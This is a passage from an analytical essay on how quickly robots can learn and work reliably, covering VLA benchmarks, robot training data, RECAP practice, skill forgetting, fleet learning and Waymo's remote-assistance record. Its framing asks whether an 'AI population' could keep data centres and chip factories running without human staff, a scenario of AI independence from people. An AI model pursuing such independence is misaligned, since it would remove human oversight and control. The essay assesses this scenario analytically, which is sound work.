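A much broader test in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) produced very different results. The researchers, who work for the robotics company Robbyant, trained a model called LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine types of two-armed robot. They compared it with three rival models on 100 tabletop tasks and four robot platforms, in 22,500 trials. They gave each model 130 demonstrations of each task on each platform. LingBot-VLA had the highest average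 success rate, at 16.9%, followed by π0.5 at 13.0% and the other two at 7.3% and 3.9%.

If a demonstration lasts half a minute, 130 of them also come to about an hour of data. So similar amounts of practice led to 99% success in one case and 17% in the other. GEN-1 had far more general training beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. The other likely explanation is that the "several simple tasks" were much easier than most of the hundred varied ones. Nobody has published results for both models on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

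Robbyant's test isn't independent, because the company built one of the models and may have been better at preparing that model than its rivals'. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its own model failed. The low scores slightly understate what the robots did. LingBot-VLA completed 35% of the steps on average, so it often got partway through a task and then made a mistake it couldn't recover from.

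Benjie Holson's household challenges are closer to a test set by an outsider. But Physical Intelligence knew the tasks in advance and collected recordings for most of them before its robots scored 52%. The result shows how quickly a company can teach a robot a difficult task, which is valuable, but the tasks were no longer unfamiliar by the time of the test. π0.7 later did some of the tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, about as well as models tuned for each one, but those tasks were in its training data too.

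RoboCasa365 tests robot models in simulated kitchens, so any developer can run it. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained four existing models on 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks, then tested them on 50 tasks. The best model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded 43% of the time on single skills such as opening a drawer, 9.6% on longer tasks it had practised, and 4.4% on longer tasks it hadn't. π0.5 scored 39.6%, 7.1% and 1.2% on the same three measures. Some of the benchmark's creators work at NVIDIA, which makes GR00T, but they say the results don't prove that GR00T is the better model.

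Much of the drop comes from the length of the tasks rather than their novelty. A robot that succeeds at each skill 43% of the time would complete three in a row about 8% of the time, which is close to the 9.6% success rate on longer tasks the robot had practised. The researchers chose practised and unpractised tasks of similar difficulty, so the further fall to 4.4% on unpractised tasks is the effect of novelty. For π0.5, success fell by more than 80% from practised to unpractised tasks. The models had trained in these kitchens, so success rates might have been even lower in unfamiliar ones.

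All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and π0.7 or GEN-1.5 would probably do better. Exame points out that claims like Physical Intelligence's are hard for outsiders to check because there are no widely accepted benchmarks. Until developers submit their newest models to tests like these, companies testing their own robots will report the best results, and outsiders or rivals testing older models will report the worst.

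### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described the difference in quantity between robot data and text as a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. That is 876 million hours of reading day and night.

The largest collections of robot data are much smaller, though they are growing fast. LingBot-VLA's 20,000 hours amount to a little over two years of nonstop recording. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, according to *ActionCodec2* (2026), a paper on encoding robot movements. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports that GEN-1 was trained on over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. Even that is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

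The comparison is rough, because an hour of video contains far more information than an hour of reading, although most of it is repetitive. Robot models also start from networks that have already learned from text and images, so they don't have to learn what a cup is from robot data. Nobody knows how many hours a generally capable robot would need, and it could be far fewer than 876 million.

If developers did need that much data, they could hire people to collect it. Working 2,000 hours a year, about 440,000 operators, each with a robot, could do it in one year. Robots could also record data as they work. A fleet of 10,000 robots running 20 hours a day would collect 73 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's figure in 12 years. But most of those hours would show the same few jobs, and variety seems to matter more than volume.

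Ai and colleagues tested whether varied training data helps π0.7 with new tasks. They trained one version without the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did significantly worse on new tasks than the second.

People can collect varied data more cheaply than robots can, by wearing cameras or using handheld grippers during their normal work. Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning* says that GEN-1's 500,000 hours of data came from recording humans. π0.7 also learned from videos filmed from a person's point of view. Ordinary video doesn't record motor commands or the grip force that Brooks worries about. A handheld gripper partly solves this problem because it has the same shape as the robot's gripper, which makes its movements easier to copy.

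Simulation requires even less human effort. For each of 60 simple skills, RoboCasa365 used a program called MimicGen to turn 100 human demonstrations into 10,000 by adapting the recorded movements to new arrangements of objects. This produced 1,615 hours of data that nobody had to act out. But the program only varies tasks that people have already demonstrated, so it can't generate a new method, such as a way to free a stuck bolt.

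Simulators also simplify how surfaces grip, how cloth folds and how a cable springs back, so a robot can learn a grasp that works only because the simulated object never slips. Simulated scores can therefore be misleading. LingBot-VLA succeeded 88.6% of the time on a simulated benchmark called RoboTwin, and 86.7% in randomised scenes, but only 16.9% on the real tabletop tasks. The real tasks were different and probably harder, so poor physics doesn't account for the whole difference.

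### Whether more data reliably makes robots better

Developers of language models found that errors fall along a smooth curve as they add data and computing power. These patterns, known as scaling laws, let them predict how good a larger model would be before they paid to train it. If robots follow the same laws, then money and time would mostly solve the data shortage.

The evidence so far points that way but covers a narrow range. Wu and colleagues trained versions of LingBot-VLA on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of data, and success kept rising with no sign of levelling off. That is less than a sevenfold increase, whereas researchers have checked the scaling laws for language models over increases of many thousandfold. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that robot models improve predictably with data and computing power. Ars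 Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that the company presented GEN-0 as a proof of concept for this idea. Generalist AI sells robot models and owns what it calls the world's largest collection of robot training data, so it would benefit if investors believed the claim.

More data can also make a robot worse. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 to fold laundry on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings, and on all of them. Without quality labels, adding the poorer recordings could reduce performance, because the model imitated clumsy folding as well as good folding. When each recording was labelled for speed and quality, performance kept improving as more were added, because the developers could ask for fast, high-quality folding. So more data helps if developers know how to use it, which they are still working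 out.

Even a perfectly smooth curve might be too shallow to be useful. Suppose LingBot-VLA's failure rate on the tabletop tasks, 83%, fell by a fixed proportion each time developers doubled its 20,000 hours of general training data. The data it would need to get the failure rate down to 1% depends enormously on that proportion:

| Share of failures that each doubling removes | Doublings needed | Total data |
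|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.4 | 1.7 million hours |
| 30% | 12.4 | 110 million hours |
| 20% | 19.8 | 18 billion hours |

The amount of data in the first row is only about three times what GEN-1 trained on, and the amount in the last is about twenty times Goldberg's figure for text. These rates are illustrative, and better algorithms or sensors could shorten the process. But performance rises with data in all three rows, so we can infer very little from that trend about when robots will be reliable.

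*Foundation Models in Robotics*, a review by Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), lists the scarcity of data and the data's bias towards particular robot bodies among the field's main challenges. Maintenance adds a further difficulty, because datasets quickly fill up with common situations while the ones that stop a mechanic are inherently rare. A fleet of robots that changed a million pumps might record only a few hundred bolts rusted in place behind a pipe, and many of those recordings would show a robot failing to move the bolt.

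## Can robots learn on the job?

Training data may never contain enough rusted bolts, so a robot that has to free one may need to learn from the bolt in front of it. A mechanic learns on the job in several ways. She changes her approach when the wrench slips, works faster after freeing a dozen bolts, picks up valve repairs without forgetting how pumps work, and tells her colleagues what she found out. For robots, these are separate technical problems:

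- A robot can adapt during a single attempt while its neural network stays the same. The network's input includes a record of what has happened so far, so its next movement can change after a slip. The robot loses the lesson when its memory clears.
- A robot can practise one task by reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, and a training program adjusts the network to make successful movements more likely.
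- A robot can learn a succession of tasks, which only helps if it keeps its earlier skills.
- Many robots can pool their experience. Developers retrain one model on the combined recordings, then copy it to every robot.

When an unforeseen breakdown is urgent or failed attempts do damage, a robot has to adapt during the attempt. Both could be true of the cooling pump. The servers overheat while the robot works, and each slip of the wrench rounds off the bolt a little more, so the robot can't have 300 tries. Practice and pooled experience would help with later bolts like this one.

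When a breakdown is less urgent, robots have more time to practise the repair. If the data centre has a spare pump, they could rust twenty bolts on a mock-up and practise on them for a week. An AI population with plenty of spare equipment could therefore survive with robots that learn more slowly than a population with no reserves could.

Developers have shown little of this kind of adaptation so far. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 can imitate a short demonstration without further training, but a robot facing an unforeseen fault has no demonstration to imitate. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system called MEM, which lets its models do complex tasks that last more than ten minutes. A robot needs something like this to keep track of having tried oil without success, but it would still have to work out what to try next.

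### How RECAP turns attempts into training

There is better evidence for practice, which also fixes a weakness of imitation. A robot that learned by imitation will sometimes put its gripper slightly off target. That puts it in a situation slightly different from those in its training recordings, which makes a bigger mistake more likely. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025), this is why it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

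The company's method, called RECAP, lets a robot learn from its own mistakes as well as from human demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used it to teach a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Developers start with a general model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task.
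2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.
3. The developers train a second network, the value function, to look at the camera images and estimate how much longer the task will take. It learns to give a very low value when failure is likely.
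4. They use the value function to grade each action by whether it left the robot better or worse off than expected.
5. They retrain the policy on all the recordings, including the bad ones, with the grades attached.
6. When the robot goes to work, its input always includes the label "Advantage: positive", which asks for the kind of action that earned a good grade.

The method uses a value function because a mistake can cause problems much later. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle, it may have trouble only when it tries to lock the holder in place. The value function can learn to give the grasp itself a low score.

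The grade is called the advantage. During practice, Amin and colleagues calculate it over 50 steps, which is one second of movement:

A_t = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, r is the reward for each step, and V is the value function's estimate. The reward is −1 per step, so V is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose V is −1,000 just before the robot grasps the filter holder, and the grasp takes 50 steps. After a good grasp, V might be −900, and the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. After a crooked grasp, V might fall to −1,200, and the advantage is −250. The researchers also rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, but the method works the same way.

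An action gets a positive label, I_t, if its advantage is above a threshold. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own practice counts as positive, and they always count human corrections as positive. They then train the policy to minimise this quantity, averaged over the recordings:

−log π(a_t | o_t, ℓ) − α log π(a_t | I_t, o_t, ℓ)

Here π(a_t | …) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action a_t, ℓ is the instruction, and α sets the weight of the second term. The policy learns to predict what the robot or operator did, both with and without a label marking whether the action was good. In practice, the researchers get much the same effect by hiding the label 30% of the time.

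Suppose 20% of the recorded grasps came from above and 80% from the side. If 90% of the grasps from above earned a positive label, but only 10% of those from the side did, then 18% of all grasps were from above with a positive label and 8% were from the side with one. A policy given the positive label as input will grasp from above 18/26, or 69%, of the time. The robot then collects new attempts with the improved policy, and the process can start again.

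The same arithmetic implies that if none of the recorded attempts used heat on a stuck bolt, no label could make the policy use it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots find new solutions only through random variation and human corrections. RECAP is good at making a robot do its best more often, but an unexpected problem may require something the robot has never done.

### What the practice achieved

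Data from practice more than doubled the number of espressos made successfully per hour. It also more than doubled hourly output for button-up shirts, one of the hardest kinds of laundry, and roughly halved failures on both tasks. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice raised output by 50%. Box assembly got slower after the first round, then reached twice its original output after the second. Success rates were around 90% or higher on every task except laundry with varied items.

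Going from 90% success to the 99.99% in the earlier illustration would take about ten such halvings, but the researchers tested at most two rounds. The later halvings might be harder, because a robot that rarely fails has few failures to learn from.

In one test, the researchers tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. The robot eventually succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned entirely by reinforcement learning, without human corrections. But the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

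The company also filmed some long runs, in which the robot folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of clothing in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. It made espresso for 13 hours according to Amin and colleagues, or from 5:30am to 11:30pm according to the company's website. These runs suggest the robot can keep going for a working day, though the company could choose which runs to show.

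### How a robot compares with a trainee

Amin and colleagues don't say how many hours the robots practised, but they give the number of attempts and the time limit for a successful one. Multiplying the two gives a rough upper estimate, assuming every attempt ended by then.

| Task | Attempts without help | Attempts with human corrections | Robot time at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, two rounds | 600 | 0 | 33 hours |
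| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 102 hours |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 47 hours |
| Boxes, two rounds | 1,200 | 720 | 320 hours |

The box figures come from the main text. The appendix describes the 600 unaided attempts in each round as demonstrations, which would mean more human work. All the figures exclude the original demonstrations of each task.

A new employee could probably learn to fold these boxes in an hour or two. The employee has a lifetime of experience handling things, since an 18-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours. But the robot's model had also trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, along with images and text from the web. Prior experience may therefore explain less of the difference than it seems to, and people may learn more from each attempt.

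A human trainee also needs less help than the robots did. She can check whether a box has come out right and fetch another piece of cardboard herself. For the robots, people judged the results, reset the scene for the next attempt and supplied hundreds of corrections. Corrections aren't always necessary, since nobody had to steer the robot while it practised with T-shirts and shorts, but someone still had to label the results and reset the scene.

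### Practice before RECAP, and in simulation

Robots had learned from practice with human help before RECAP. HIL-SERL, a 2024 method from the University of California, Berkeley, had a person watch a real robot and take over when it went wrong. The robots learned precise jobs, such as inserting computer parts, within hours. HIL-SERL was closer to online learning than RECAP because it updated the policy during practice. RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model and repeats. But HIL-SERL trained a small network for a single task, while RECAP can improve a large general model.

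Simulated robots need far fewer resources to practise. In *Z-1* (2026), the Zioneer Robot Team fine-tuned π0.5 on 1,199 demonstrations of simulated kitchen tasks and then let it practise. Its average success rate over 24 tasks rose from 67.4% to 80.6%. The rate improved most on tasks with sinks and taps, from 63.2% to 94.3%, while stove tasks remained difficult.

Z-1 learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the program makes the movements in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely. When the task is turning a tap, much of the difference between attempts may come from how the arm approached the tap, even if turning it is the difficult part. The program can therefore run one approach, copy the state of the simulated kitchen, and start all the attempts from that point.

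Nobody can copy a real kitchen this way. A person or robot can put the objects back roughly where they were, but can't restore a bolt that has already slipped eight times to its original condition. Z-1's results show that practice can improve these models a lot when resets are effortless and exact, but not how much practice a real robot would need.

### Keeping old skills

Practising one task at a time can also make a robot forget others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same internal numbers, called weights, for different skills. Training only on valves changes those weights to suit valves, and the robot may get much worse at pumps. RECAP mostly avoids this by training a separate model for each task. Even between rounds of the same task, the developers go back to the original general model and retrain it on all the task's data, because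 they found this helps to stop the model drifting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They taught π0.5 five one-armed tasks in sequence, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, then did the same with five two-armed tasks. The robot learned each task by imitating 300 to 500 demonstrations. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

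| Training | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After learning the one-armed tasks in sequence, the robot scored 85 on the last task and zero on the second. Replay, which mixes some demonstrations from earlier tasks into the training for each new one, prevented most of this forgetting. Keeping 2% of the demonstrations was enough to stop earlier skills getting worse on average. Replay also beat training on all five tasks at once, but for the one-armed tasks most of that gap comes from a single task on which joint training scored 33.

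Other researchers have found much less forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), Hu, Shim and colleagues trained models on one simulated task after another without replay. On three groups of tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81%, from 56% to 93%, and from 83% to 90%. Performance on earlier tasks fell by one percentage point or less on average, and in one group it improved. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly found that large pretrained models keep their skills well with very little replay, according to a summary by Zhu and colleagues.

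Zhu and colleagues think that simulated tests make the models look more capable than they are, because the tasks resemble each other and the models may have seen them during their original training. Some earlier studies also used data from future tasks to set the scale of the robot's movements, which a robot learning on the job couldn't do.

But Hu and colleagues also trained their models differently. They used reinforcement learning, so the models learned from their own attempts, while Zhu and colleagues' robot had to copy human demonstrations. Learning from its own attempts probably changes a model less, because it is adjusting things it already does. Hu and colleagues also used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

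W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, B might be 1,000 by 8 and A might be 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Hu and colleagues found that forgetting increased significantly if they removed LoRA, reinforcement learning or the large pretrained model, so the two sets of results are compatible. Someone could test whether the training method or the simulator matters more by trying Hu and colleagues' recipe on the real tasks.

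A newer study, which shares some researchers with the real-robot test, suggests that replay is less dependable than it appeared from the scores of 97.2. A robot model usually outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, and a program converts them into movements using a scale based on the training data. An output of 0.5 would turn a joint by half a degree if the scale for pressing a button ran from −1° to 1°, but by five degrees if the scale for folding a towel ran from −10° to 10°. Changing the scale between tasks can therefore spoil old skills, even with replay.

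*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of setting the scale on real robots, all with replay. Keeping the scale from the first task scored 97.2 on both original sequences, but only 45.7 and 68.0 when the same tasks came in a different order. Recalculating the scale for each new task scored 59.0 on average. The researchers' own method set the scale from eight varied sets of movements, recorded before any of the tasks, and never changed it. It averaged 95.3 across all four sequences, with almost no forgetting.

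This is good progress on a problem that looked severe a few months earlier, but each sequence contained only five tasks. Zhu and colleagues also report success with a sequence of ten. A maintenance robot might need thousands of skills. Hong and colleagues' replay memory holds a fixed number of demonstrations, shared among all the earlier tasks. With 500 demonstrations per task, it would hold 100 in total, or 25 for each of four earlier tasks. After a thousand tasks, it would hold none for most of them. Developers could make the memory bigger, but nobody knows how big it would have to be. The robots also learned every new task from human demonstrations, so these experiments tested how well robots keep old skills rather than whether they can acquire new ones without people.

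### Learning from a whole fleet

Developers can copy what one robot learns to all the others, which gives robots a large advantage over human trainees. Suppose a fault occurs once in every ten years of work. A human mechanic might see it four times in her career, while a fleet of 10,000 robots would encounter it about 1,000 times a year. If each encounter slightly improved the robots' shared model, the fleet could become expert at faults that individual mechanics rarely see.

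Amin and colleagues pooled attempts from three or four robots at a time, all doing the same task with similar equipment. That is too few robots to test whether a large fleet could learn this way. Physical Intelligence expects that robots' own experience could become their largest source of training data, but such a fleet would need a way to judge millions of attempts without people labelling them. Retraining would also have to preserve thousands of skills, or one bad update could make every robot worse at the same time.

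Fleet learning would make robots that learn slowly much more useful, but it would not help the first robot that meets a new fault. Fleet learning could still be enough for self-sufficient AI if the first failure stopped only one pump, but not if the fault appeared everywhere at once, for example because every robot had the same defective part.

### What the chip workers know

Lee's thought experiment about the chip industry raises the question of learning on the job at a much larger scale. He thinks the industry might take decades to restart without its staff. Cotra answers that AI systems could train on the staff's unwritten knowledge beforehand or work it out later by trial and error, and the two discuss both possibilities further.

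Training on the work beforehand depends on whether anyone has a reason to do it. Lee wonders how much a chip factory would gain by replacing its staff, since it would save their wages but might not run any faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is preparing to make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suggests that the difficulty of passing on the experts' knowledge may limit how many can be built. If so, companies have an even stronger reason to capture that knowledge, which supports Cotra's argument.

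But Lee also expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that people stay partly because the machines sometimes need fixing. Training beforehand helps least with new faults, because there is nothing to record until they happen. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, added that suppliers further up the chain have less incentive to automate. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would do that work. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was broad.

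The speed of learning by trial and error depends on how quickly results come back. When a robot tries to fold a shirt, the result is clear within 200 seconds. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps over a couple of months or more, and a bad setting near the start may show up only in tests of the finished chip. If each trial took ten weeks, an AI could run only about five a year one after another. It could try many settings at once and measure the wafers partway through, so decades seems too long an estimate for a very capable AI to learn chipmaking, but it couldn't learn as quickly as a robot can learn to fold shirts.

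The thought experiment is also harsher than what AI systems would probably face. By the time they could run a factory, they would probably have been reading its sensor records and advising its staff for years. Lee allows for this, saying that some AI might already have the information the others need.

### Whether AI research could speed up robot learning

Cotra expects automated AI research to produce systems that need far less data, which would let robots learn from less practice. Humans can learn to fold a box in a few attempts, so the robots' 1,920 attempts aren't a fundamental requirement. Better algorithms can also get more from the same data. Amin and colleagues trained robots with two older reinforcement learning methods on the data from RECAP's laundry practice, and with both methods the robots folded far fewer items per hour than with RECAP.

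An AI could also take over much of the human work. Amin and colleagues suggest that robots could learn to reset their own scenes, and other researchers have tried to automate labels and corrections. Automating this work might matter more than reducing the number of attempts a robot needs to learn a task, because a robot that can practise alone all night doesn't need to learn as fast as a person.

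Lee's objection about testing rockets applies here too, because robot experiments happen in real time. Each round of box practice involved 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, split across three robots, or up to about 53 hours per robot.

This is a less serious problem if the experiments can run side by side. With 96 robots, each round of practice would take at most 100 minutes, so an AI researcher could do several rounds a day if it could retrain the model quickly enough. Testing can also be split across robots. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each box takes ten minutes, that is 500 hours of robot time however fast the robot learned, but 96 robots could do it in just over five hours.

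For tasks that take minutes, having to learn in the physical world mainly slows researchers who have too few robots. It is a more serious limit for work on wafers, for parts that wear out over years, and for faults too rare to produce on purpose. Simulation would help least with repair work, because it models contact and wear poorly. Cotra may well be right that automated research would make robots learn much faster, but this would probably improve how they handle shirts and boxes long before it improved their work in chip factories.

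### How to tell when robots can learn on the job

"Mature" online learning is too vague to test unless somebody says what to measure. The last column below is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Measure | Best evidence so far | Mature online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar faults fixed on the first visit, with outsiders choosing the faults | Imitation of short demonstrations; memory for tasks of over ten minutes | As many as a mechanic who hasn't seen them either |
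| Attempts needed to learn a new task | 600 for simple laundry and 1,920 for boxes, at roughly 90% success | No more than a human trainee needs |
| Human help for each new task | Labels and resets, and often hundreds of corrections | One explanation or demonstration |
| Loss of earlier skills | Almost none after five tasks, with replay | Almost none after thousands, in any order |
| Sharing between robots | Three or four robots practising the same task | Thousands of robots can use a new skill within days, with no loss of others |

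A fair test would also count the equipment a robot breaks while learning. A trainee who ruins one stuck bolt before learning to free the next has done better than a robot that ruins fifty. Because factories and power stations change over time, the test should run for at least a year, without engineers retraining the robots by hand. Developers could then compare how many attempts a robot needs to fix its tenth new fault and its hundredth. A mechanic usually needs fewer attempts as she gains experience, because she learns how machines tend to fail.

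## What do robots already at work show?

No robot has yet faced a year-long test like that. But companies have put millions of robots to work, some for more than a decade, so we can look at how much human help they need outside the laboratory and how long a working machine takes to come into wide use.

### Waymo since 2009

Waymo has the best-documented record of any robot that works in public. According to LexisNexis, the company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project.

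| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a prototype |
| 2020 | The public can hail driverless cars in part of the Phoenix area |
| May 2024 | About 50,000 paid rides a week |
| December 2025 | More than 2,500 cars, and over 14 million rides expected for the year |
| February 2026 | About 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week |
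| Late 2026 | Over 4,000 cars, 15 markets and about 500,000 paid rides a week |

The 2024 figure comes from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* and the 2025 total from Fortune (2025). The latest fleet size is in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

Waymo took 11 years to get from the start of the project to a driverless service for the public. Weekly rides later grew tenfold in about two years, doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has since slowed. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the April peak. Overall, Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, while Uber arranges more than 30 million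 trips and deliveries a day worldwide.

Part of the reason is that Waymo expands city by city. It maps the streets, tests its cars there with a specialist behind the wheel, and then gradually lets passengers in. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes this process in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 2,100 cars, over half the fleet, in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas that month, and about 50 in Houston.

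Waymo has also started with easier places. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) that the state's permissive rules attracted the companies and that mild weather may have helped. Denver is the most northerly city Waymo serves, and the company is still testing its cars in snow. Enlarging an existing service seems quicker than opening a new one. In October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to five service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

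Tesla may be able to expand faster. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. But registrations don't show whether the cars are carrying passengers or how often a person has to help them.

### One remote helper for 43 cars

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote agent, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle. The agent doesn't steer the car. Waymo told Congress that some US staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph but had only done so in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

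Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 full-time employees, far fewer than the thousands of drivers the cars would otherwise need.

It is harder to find out how often the agents step in. Seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's regulator does publish a count of stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car. Hubbard reports 161,824 of them for July to September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Based on the Bloomberg estimate of the Californian fleet, that is a little less than one stop per car per day.

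If the whole fleet had needed help at that rate in February, each agent would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. The agents presumably spend time on other requests too, including some without a stop, but Waymo also needs spare staff for busy periods.

Waymo's ratio of one remote helper to 43 cars works only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop and take turns at junctions with dead traffic lights, but many of them froze, and the remote team couldn't keep up. GSMinfo reports that the cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day. People had to clear about 60 of them from the roads by hand, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

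The remote helpers can also be wrong. The Markey report cites a federal investigation into a case where a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo had said its cars could reject bad advice.

Some of the people who keep Waymo's service going don't work for the company. During the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* says that Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the technology. The figure of 70 agents excludes these responders and the workers who clean, charge and repair the cars.

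### Safer than a driver, and still confused by roadworks

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This is the company's own comparison, but the state data also look good. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California between July and September 2026, including light contact, or six per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

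Even so, the cars have repeatedly had trouble with situations most drivers would understand at a glance. Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 because cars were driving into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to fix the problem, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Then three of its cars drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

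CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May. The problem came back even though the company knew about it, had a large fleet to learn from and had months to work on it. This is what Lee means when he says nobody could predict how long the step from 99% to 99.99% would take.

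Water has been a similar problem. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after some drove onto flooded roads in Texas. In November, after cars stalled in heavy rain, it suspended its San Francisco service ahead of more storms (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*). Earlier, on the Fourth of July, cars ran out of charge in gridlocked traffic, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

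Self-driving cars can have a good safety record even though they sometimes get confused, because crashes mostly happen in ordinary traffic, where the cars avoid the errors that distracted or drunk drivers make. A robot can therefore be better than people on average and still depend on them in unusual cases.

Waymo isn't profitable yet, according to GSMinfo, though it takes in more than $350 million a year. Nearly half the miles its cars drove in California last quarter had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that has grown faster than demand.

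### Simpler machines in simpler places

Starship's delivery robots have a much easier job than Waymo's cars. They carry meals along the pavement at four miles an hour, so they can hardly hurt anyone. In Cotra and Lee, Lee recalls going to see them at George Mason University about six years earlier and writing that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its fleet was still in the low thousands in 2025.

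Lee guesses that Starship's robots spread slowly because the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, people still had to maintain them, and delivering lunch earns too little to pay for fast expansion. He doesn't think they needed a technical breakthrough. If he is right, a robot that works well can still spread slowly for purely commercial reasons, even where its failures do little harm. The example is weaker evidence about how fast robots would spread in more valuable work.

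Amazon shows how far simple robots can spread when one company controls the building. It bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva in 2012 and had more than a million robots by 2025. Many of them slide under a stack of shelves and carry it across a floor that Amazon has laid out for them. The Week's *The robot revolution* says robots help with about 75% of the company's deliveries. At a site in Shreveport, Louisiana, around 1,000 robots move pallets, take items out of storage bins and load packages onto carts.

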